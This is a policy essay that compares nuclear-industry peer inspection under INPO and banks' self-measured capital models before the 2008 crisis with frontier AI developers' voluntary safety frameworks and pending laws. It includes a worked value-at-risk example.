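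INPO had no legal power to close Peach Bottom, so it needed the backing of the NRC, which can revoke a plant's licence or refuse to renew it. King and Lenox recount that Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". According to StoneTurn's study of health and safety in the industry, the NRC keeps full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant and had a budget of about $1 billion a year around 2010.

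Insurance gave utilities another reason to listen to INPO. They insure their plants through a company they own jointly, which looks at INPO's grades at least once a year and charges the best-rated plants less. It also expects its customers to belong to INPO or arrange equivalent oversight. Ellis lists insurance rates among the ways INPO holds its members to account.

American plants have since become much more reliable. They produced less than half of their maximum possible output in the early 1970s and about 91% in 2010. Unplanned shutdowns became rarer after Three Mile Island, and there had been no other major accident by 2012. But Taylor and Wolak also credit changes at the NRC, mergers that put more plants under experienced operators, and pricing schemes that rewarded reliable plants. INPO plausibly helped, but its effect has not been measured, because all the utilities joined and researchers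 can't make the comparison between members and non-members that they made for Responsible Care.

Some critics thought the regulator was too weak. POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) took its title from an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had essentially left the industry to regulate itself. In 1985, an NRC commissioner had said that the agency put the chance of another severe accident within twenty years at about 50%. No such accident happened in that time, but at even odds this is weak evidence against the estimate. If the critics were right, INPO did more to regulate the industry than the official division of labour suggests, though every plant still needed a federal licence.

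### Which conditions frontier AI meets

Andrew King, who studied Responsible Care with Lenox, later concluded that effective programmes use outside pressure or the threat of government regulation to discipline their members, and judge compliance clearly and impartially. His summary is in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* The chemical and nuclear programmes differed in both respects, and in several others.

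| Condition | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Few companies | About 180 members, and well over 1,000 companies outside | All the nuclear utilities |
| Shared fate | A bad name for the industry | Possible closure of every plant |
| Inspection | Companies assessed themselves | Peers visited every two years |
| Sanctions | Expulsion, which nobody had faced | Grades, insurance rates and reports to the NRC |
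| Legal backing | No regulator enforced the codes | The NRC could close a plant |

Frontier AI most resembles nuclear power in having few firms. Six companies signed the White House accord, and twelve had published safety frameworks by December 2025. But regulators limited what utilities could earn, so a utility had little to gain from running a nuclear plant dangerously hard. AI developers compete for customers, and Aldwick lost some when it delayed its model. Taylor and Wolak feared that competition would weaken restraint even in nuclear power. In the newer electricity markets, a plant that cost about $15 per megawatt-hour to run could sometimes sell its electricity for $3,000 per megawatt-hour, which would tempt its owner to postpone a safety shutdown.

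AI developers partly share a reputation, and a catastrophe at one could bring strict laws or a forced pause for all. An accident abroad might be enough, since several European countries decided to give up nuclear power after the Fukushima disaster in Japan. The threat is weaker if the economy comes to depend on AI. Taylor and Wolak make this point about banks, which nobody expects a government to abolish after a crisis. Events in 2026 also give reason to doubt the threat. OpenAI released a more capable model within two months of disclosing the Hugging Face break-in, and its rivals stayed in business too. A developer may hope to win customers from a competitor that has an accident.

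*Inspection by peers.* Frontier developers have nothing like INPO's visits. Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor, who reports to that company's board. Borrowing inspectors from rivals would be difficult, because an Anthropic engineer who spent two weeks inside OpenAI would learn valuable secrets. The head of the American offshore drilling regulator warned of the same problem when officials considered an INPO for that industry after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. Nuclear inspectors also knew from decades of experience what a well-run plant looked like, whereas AI developers still disagree about how to test for the worst dangers. A permanent staff bound to secrecy could protect companies' secrets but would not resolve that disagreement.

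The accord contains no penalties. The Future of Life Institute publishes grades, but its experts cannot inspect a developer's offices, and a bad grade does not raise the developer's insurance premium. Copying the nuclear insurance scheme would not be enough, because it covers damage to the utilities' own plants, which an accident could destroy. If someone used a developer's model to make a pathogen, the developer's computers would be unharmed. An insurer would therefore care about the developer's precautions only if it also covered harm to third parties and the courts held the developer liable for that harm.

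Developers faced several legal threats in late 2026, including California's SB 53, the Illinois audit law and the federal bills. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, and no other law looked likely, voluntary safeguards would be a waste of money for companies like Brant, as the bottom half of the table of costs shows. Even now the threat is less immediate than the one nuclear utilities faced. When the utilities created INPO, the NRC could already close a plant without a new law from Congress, as it later did at Peach Bottom. No American agency has a comparable standing power to stop a frontier developer from training or releasing a model. INPO is therefore a good precedent for adding peer inspection to binding regulation, but a poor one for relying on responsible companies instead of regulation.

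## Banks' internal risk management before 2008

American nuclear utilities inspected one another, but a federal agency could still close their plants. Banks also had powerful regulators, but in the decade before the 2008 financial crisis those regulators increasingly let the largest banks measure their own risk, and used the results to decide how much capital each bank needed. Capital is the funding that comes from a bank's owners, so it absorbs losses before the bank's creditors lose anything. It is expensive, and a bank could hold less of it if its own model produced a low estimate of risk.

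### Why regulators accepted the banks' own models

In April 1993 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors from leading economies, proposed a standard formula for market risk, the risk of losing money when prices move. Banks asked to use their own models instead. The Committee agreed, with conditions, and its members were to apply the new rules by the end of 1997, according to its *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks* (1996). The American version required any bank with significant exposure to market risk to use its own model, according to the summary in the Federal Register's *Risk-Based Capital Standards* (1996). Basel II, a broader 2004 agreement, extended the idea to loans by letting approved banks use their own estimates of how likely borrowers were to default.

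Some banks told the Committee that their models were so precise that they needed no safety margin. The Committee replied with a list of weaknesses: extreme price movements happen more often than the usual statistics assume, the past is not always a good guide, and models can't adequately capture exceptional events. It also warned that a short run of data could produce a very low measure of risk if it came from "an unusually long stable period in the markets". It therefore made banks multiply their results by at least three, and by more if the model had performed badly against the bank's actual gains and losses. But it also gave the banks some of what they wanted. If their supervisor accepted the evidence, for example, they could now assume that losses on shares and currencies would not all arrive together.

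Supporters of this approach thought banks understood their own business better than officials could. Alan Greenspan, who chaired the US Federal Reserve for 18 years, wrote in early 2008 that loan officers "know far more about the risks and workings of their counterparties" than bank regulators do. In Britain, the Financial Services Authority (FSA) had based its "light-touch" supervision on similar beliefs, which The Independent summarised as the view that markets generally correct themselves and that managers and directors are better placed than regulators to identify risk.

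Banks also had a great deal to lose, so Greenspan expected them to protect their shareholders' money without being told to. Banking had its own version of the pacing problem. Representative Tom Davis told a hearing in October 2008 that markets constantly evolve while regulators "tend to remain static" (House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, *The Financial Crisis and the Role of Federal Regulators*, 2008). A bank could update its model much faster than governments could renegotiate an international agreement.

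All three reasons now appear in the case for letting frontier AI developers manage their own risks. They had some merit in banking too. A single formula for every bank would have treated a well-hedged portfolio like a reckless one, and the banks did have better data than their supervisors.

### How value at risk works

The models calculated value at risk, the loss that a bank should rarely exceed over a given period. The 1996 rules used 99% confidence and ten trading days, so a bank would expect a larger loss in only one ten-day period out of a hundred. The figure does not show how much larger that loss might be.

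Suppose a bank owns $1 billion of bonds with a daily volatility of 0.3%. Volatility is the standard deviation of the price changes, a measure of how widely they spread around their average. If the changes follow a bell curve with an average of zero, the price falls by more than 2.33 standard deviations on only 1% of days. The one-day value at risk is therefore $1 billion × 0.003 × 2.33, or about $7 million.

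If each day's change is independent of the last, the spread grows with the square root of time, so the ten-day figure is √10, or about 3.16, times the daily one, which is about $22 million. The rules set the bank's capital at the previous day's value at risk or three times its average over the past sixty business days, whichever was higher. In a steady market, the bank therefore had to hold about $66 million.

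Now suppose the market becomes turbulent and volatility rises to 1.5%.

| | Calm market | Turbulent market |
|---|---|---|
| Daily volatility | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| One-day value at risk | $7 million | $35 million |
| Ten-day value at risk | $22 million | $110 million |
| Three times the ten-day figure | $66 million | $331 million |

The bank owns the same bonds as before, but their value at risk is now $110 million and the bank holds only $66 million of capital. The multiplier of three was supposed to cover the model's weaknesses, but volatility has risen fivefold, which is more than the multiplier can cover. Under the bell curve, the chance of a ten-day loss of more than $66 million was practically zero in the calm market and is about 8% in the turbulent one.

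The bank's model might also react slowly to a rise in volatility. If it gives equal weight to each of the past 250 trading days, then after 20 turbulent days it estimates volatility at only about 0.5%. It reports a value at risk of $38 million, and the sixty-day rule requires about $75 million of capital. A model that gave more weight to recent days would react faster, but the last crisis would also stop affecting its estimates sooner.

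When the requirement catches up, the bank has to find another $265 million or sell bonds. If many banks sell at once, prices fall further and volatility rises again. *The Turner Review*, which the FSA published in March 2009, points out that value at risk treats each bank as if its own trades did not affect the market. The danger to the system may be greatest when measured risk is lowest, because a low figure encourages every bank to take on more risk.

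Real banks held much less capital than the one in this example, partly because a mixed and hedged portfolio has a lower value at risk than a single block of bonds. *The Turner Review* gives 2007 figures for four banks, whose capital requirements for market risk ranged from 0.1% to 1.1% of their trading assets. The bank with the lowest requirement had 57% of its total assets in trading.

### The SEC's voluntary programme for investment banks

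The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulated the brokerage companies inside the big Wall Street investment banks, but no law made anyone responsible for supervising each group as a whole. Nor did any law require these groups to measure their capital or hold enough liquid assets across the whole business, as SEC chairman Christopher Cox explained in a speech. In 2004 the agency tried to fill the gap with a voluntary scheme, the Consolidated Supervised Entities programme.

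A parent company that joined the SEC's program accepted supervision of its whole group. In exchange, its brokerage could calculate its capital using mathematical models and scenario tests instead of the standard rule. The five largest investment banks joined: Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley.

The banks had another reason to join the voluntary American programme, according to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008). The European Union would significantly restrict their European business unless an American regulator supervised each group as a whole, so joining helped them satisfy a binding European rule. This is close to the deemed compliance that OpenAI asked California for in 2025, and it had the same weakness, because Europe depended on the quality of the American programme's supervision.

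The programme was demanding on paper. Each bank had to hold capital of at least 10% of its risk-weighted assets under the Basel standards, or warn the SEC. It also had to open its books to inspectors and keep enough liquid assets to survive a year without unsecured loans. Unlike the six companies that signed the White House accord on AI in 2026, the banks had numerical requirements and a public agency checking whether they met them.

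Bear Stearns met the capital and liquidity requirements and still collapsed. In the week of 10 March 2008, rumours spread that it was short of cash. The programme was designed for a crisis in which a bank lost access to unsecured loans, but Bear Stearns's lenders also refused to lend against good collateral. By the weekend the firm faced bankruptcy, and JP Morgan bought it with financial support from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

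The inspector general examined the programme at the request of Senator Charles Grassley. SEC staff had known that Bear Stearns's mortgage investments exceeded the firm's own internal limits, but they did not try to restrict them. They had also known that the firm was highly leveraged, meaning its assets were so large relative to its capital that a small fall in their prices could wipe out that capital. Staff had seen that the firm's risk managers at times lacked expertise in mortgage securities and worked too close to the traders to seem independent. They had also seen that the firm reviewed its mortgage models late and could not or would not update them as conditions changed.

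The SEC's rule required outside auditors to review each bank's risk controls, but SEC staff let the banks' internal auditors do some of this work without proper authority to allow it. The SEC approved four of the five banks before it had finished inspecting them. About 13 people monitored the banks, and seven more carried out inspections.

The report shows that a bank could satisfy the programme while taking risks that the programme was supposed to catch. The inspector general had not set out to determine the cause of the collapse and did not claim that these failings caused it. SEC managers accepted 21 of the report's 26 recommendations.

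By the time the report appeared on 25 September, Lehman Brothers had announced its bankruptcy, Merrill Lynch had agreed to a sale, and the Federal Reserve was about to take over supervision of Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley. Cox ended the programme the next day. He said in the SEC's *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008) that the last six months had made it "abundantly clear that voluntary regulation does not work". He thought that letting banks leave the programme whenever they liked had weakened the SEC's authority over them.

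Cox had an obvious interest in blaming the law instead of his own agency. His staff could have pressed Bear Stearns about its mortgages even though supervision was voluntary. But his explanation is plausible as a partial one, because an official who knows that a firm can withdraw from supervision has a reason not to push it too hard.

### What Greenspan admitted

In his written testimony to a House committee on 23 October 2008, *Testimony of Dr. Alan Greenspan*, Greenspan (2008) said that people like him who had relied on lenders' self-interest to protect shareholders were in "a state of shocked disbelief". When the committee's chairman, Henry Waxman, asked whether he had been wrong, he answered "Partially". He said that he had been mistaken to presume that banks' self-interest made them the best protectors of their own shareholders, and that he had "found a flaw" in his model of how the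 world works.

This was a partial concession, though people often quote it as a complete surrender. Greenspan told the committee that most derivatives markets were still working well, apart from credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults. He expected chastened investors to restrain markets more than any new rules would. He also repeated that the loan officers he had known understood their risks better than the Federal Reserve's best regulators did.

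He may well have been right about the loan officers, but his own account of the crisis explains why their knowledge did not help. Lenders believed they could package mortgages and sell them to investors so quickly that their own shareholders' money would never be at risk, so they had little reason to check whether borrowers could repay. Experts' knowledge protects the public only if they have a reason to use it, and Anthropic drew the same distinction between AI developers' knowledge and their motives in its letter on SB 1047.

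Greenspan also blamed the data. The banks' models had generally used data from only the previous two decades, "a period of euphoria", and he thought data from periods of stress would have led to much higher capital requirements. The Basel Committee had described this danger in 1996, then set a minimum of one year of data.

Waxman pressed Greenspan on his responsibility. The Federal Reserve had the legal power to stop irresponsible mortgage lending, and a fellow governor, Edward Gramlich, had raised the problem with Greenspan around 2000. Greenspan said he doubted at the time that intervention would succeed, and expected a subcommittee to make proposals if it thought the matter serious enough. He added that he had voted for virtually every regulation the board adopted. Waxman replied that Greenspan could not have voted for rules that nobody put before the board.

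### The British and congressional reviews

*The Turner Review*, named after the FSA's chairman, Lord Turner, criticized the ideas that had guided the FSA's own work. The FSA's press release, reposted by Mondo Visione as *The Financial Services Authority Publishes "The Turner Review"* (2009), identified "an exaggerated faith in rational and self-correcting markets" as underlying the causes of the crisis. The House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Banking Crisis* said the FSA had "failed dreadfully" in supervising banks.

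The review contains some of the best evidence on whether having a lot to lose makes managers careful. Many top managers at the firms that lost most owned very large shareholdings in them, and several had chosen to put much of their cash bonuses into their firm's shares, but this did not seem to make them more aware of the risks. The review suggests that culture and personality may matter more than pay at that level, because dominant executives tend to believe in their own strategies. Complicated mathematics also made it harder for directors to judge the risks for themselves. The models gave them "false assurance" that they could ignore plainer signs of danger, such as very rapid growth.

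It also found that nobody had been watching the system as a whole, and considered this far more important than any failure to supervise an individual bank. Each bank could reasonably believe that it could sell its investments quickly in an emergency, but in mid-2007 many of them tried to sell at the same time.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis, reported in January 2011. Its majority concluded that the crisis had been avoidable and partly blamed three decades of deregulation and reliance on self-regulation by financial institutions. Four of the ten members dissented, including one who mainly blamed the government's housing policy.

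### Three common mistakes about the crisis

Before 2004, an SEC rule limited a brokerage's debt to 15 times its capital, but the limit did not apply to the whole group. A brokerage could also choose a different test, which required capital of at least 2% of certain customer-related debts. According to a popular account, the SEC abolished a leverage limit in 2004 and the investment banks then borrowed recklessly. Waxman said at the hearing that the agency had "relaxed leverage standards on Wall Street". The timing also fits that account poorly, since *The Turner Review* dates the increase in leverage from about 2003, before the SEC changed its rule, and finds it at British and other European banks as well.

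The SEC still deserves some of the blame for failing to restrain leverage. Its new programme set no limit, and the agency made no effort to reduce Bear Stearns's leverage. But this doesn't show that the SEC's rule caused the increase.

Basel II was hardly in force in the United States when American banks collapsed, though people also blame it for the collapse. The framework was still "proposed" in the title of a February 2007 government study, which the inspector general's report cites. The investment banks are a partial exception, because the SEC's programme required them to calculate their capital by Basel standards. The inspector general found that Bear Stearns had not complied with the spirit of some parts of Basel II. The older market-risk rules of 1996 had been in use for a decade.

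The 2008 crisis came from a heavily regulated industry, and overlooking this is the mistake that matters most for the AI debate. Davis blamed a "mishmash of regulations and regulators", each with too narrow a view, and denied that deregulation had caused the crisis. John Snow, a former Treasury secretary, recalled that in 2005 he had called in all the main regulators of the mortgage market and found that each saw only part of it. There were also gaps in regulation. Cox told the committee that a 2000 law had left credit default swaps, which covered $58 trillion of debt by the time he testified, completely unregulated. Even where regulation did apply, regulators had let the largest firms supply a crucial measurement themselves.

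### Limits on the models since the crisis

Regulators kept internal models but trusted them less. In 2009 the Basel Committee adopted roughly the remedy Greenspan had suggested. It required banks to calculate value at risk a second time, with data from a year of severe market stress, and to hold capital against both results. If the stressed year had a volatility of 1.5%, the bank with $1 billion of bonds would have to hold about $397 million even in a calm market, six times as much as before.

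The Committee later replaced value at risk in its capital rules with expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases. If prices follow a bell curve, the two measures are almost equal, at about $22 million for the calm bank. If extreme losses are more common than the curve predicts, expected shortfall is higher because it includes the size of the worst losses.

Two other changes limit what a bank can gain from an optimistic model. A minimum leverage ratio requires capital of at least 3% of a bank's total exposures, regardless of their estimated risk. A 2017 agreement also prevents a bank from using its own models to reduce its total risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what the regulators' standard formulas produce. It ended the use of internal models for some kinds of risk, though banks can still use them for others with their supervisor's approval. Countries have brought the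 2017 rules into force at different speeds.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Taylor and Wolak have compared banks with nuclear power stations. The comparison between banks and frontier AI developers is looser, but the central arrangement is similar, since even under SB 53 a developer chooses its own tests and thresholds. The Basel rules gave banks less freedom, because the Basel Committee fixed the confidence level, the period, the minimum amount of data and the multiplier. No American law yet specifies how a developer must measure the chance that its model will help someone make a pathogen.

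Banks could also check their models against actual losses. At 99% confidence, a bank's daily loss should exceed its one-day value at risk on two or three trading days a year, so a bank that recorded ten such days knew its model was bad. Frontier developers have no comparable record of catastrophes to check their estimates against. If banks misjudged their risks with years of daily prices to work from, there is less reason to trust a developer's estimate of something that has never happened. Several years without a catastrophe would not add much confidence either, as the calm bond market before 2008 shows.

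AI companies also have weaker incentives to be careful than banks had, because most of the harm from AI would fall on outsiders. A bank's losses fall on its own shareholders first, and many bank managers were large shareholders before 2008, so self-interest should have made banks careful if it could do so in any industry.

*The Turner Review*'s point about the whole system also applies to AI. The frameworks of Google DeepMind and OpenAI allow each company to judge a release partly by what its rivals have already released. If every developer does this, nobody is responsible for the total risk, just as no bank was responsible for what would happen when all the others tried to sell.

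Outside checks can fail too. Credit rating agencies were supposed to give investors an independent opinion of complicated mortgage products, but the banks that created the products paid for the ratings. In 2008 Standard & Poor's downgraded 23.4% of the structured products to which it had given its top grade. *The Turner Review* attributes such failures mainly to the products' short histories, their complexity and misplaced confidence in mathematical models, and describes the effect of the conflict of interest as less certain. AI auditors will face the same problems with even shorter histories, and under the White House accord the developer hires them.

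Banks differ from AI developers in ways that weaken the comparison. Bear Stearns failed because its lenders lost confidence within a week, and the failure of one bank threatened others that had lent to it or owned similar investments. AI developers do not depend on overnight loans in the same way, and a developer can go bankrupt without its models doing any harm. Capital rules also have no obvious equivalent for AI developers, because money held in reserve can absorb a bank's unforeseen losses but can't reverse a death caused by a model.

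The leaders of several AI companies have warned the public about catastrophe for years, while bank executives before 2008 mostly believed that their risks were under control. A company that expects danger is more likely to look for it. Anthropic applied its biological safeguards before it had proof that its model needed them, whereas Bear Stearns did not reduce its mortgage holdings when they exceeded its own limits. This is a good reason to trust Anthropic more than Bear Stearns, but a weaker reason to trust a developer whose leaders do not share the worry, or whose leaders share it but feel they must not fall behind.

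Opponents of regulation can point out that Bear Stearns failed even though it had a regulator, underwent inspections and met the official capital standard. A law that requires a safety plan could similarly reassure legislators while the danger grew. Newsom feared something close to this when he vetoed SB 1047. The history of the banks gives no assurance that a binding rule will work. But the rules that failed at Bear Stearns depended on the firm's own models and on its willingness to stay in the programme, and an AI law that relied on developers in the same way would share both weaknesses.
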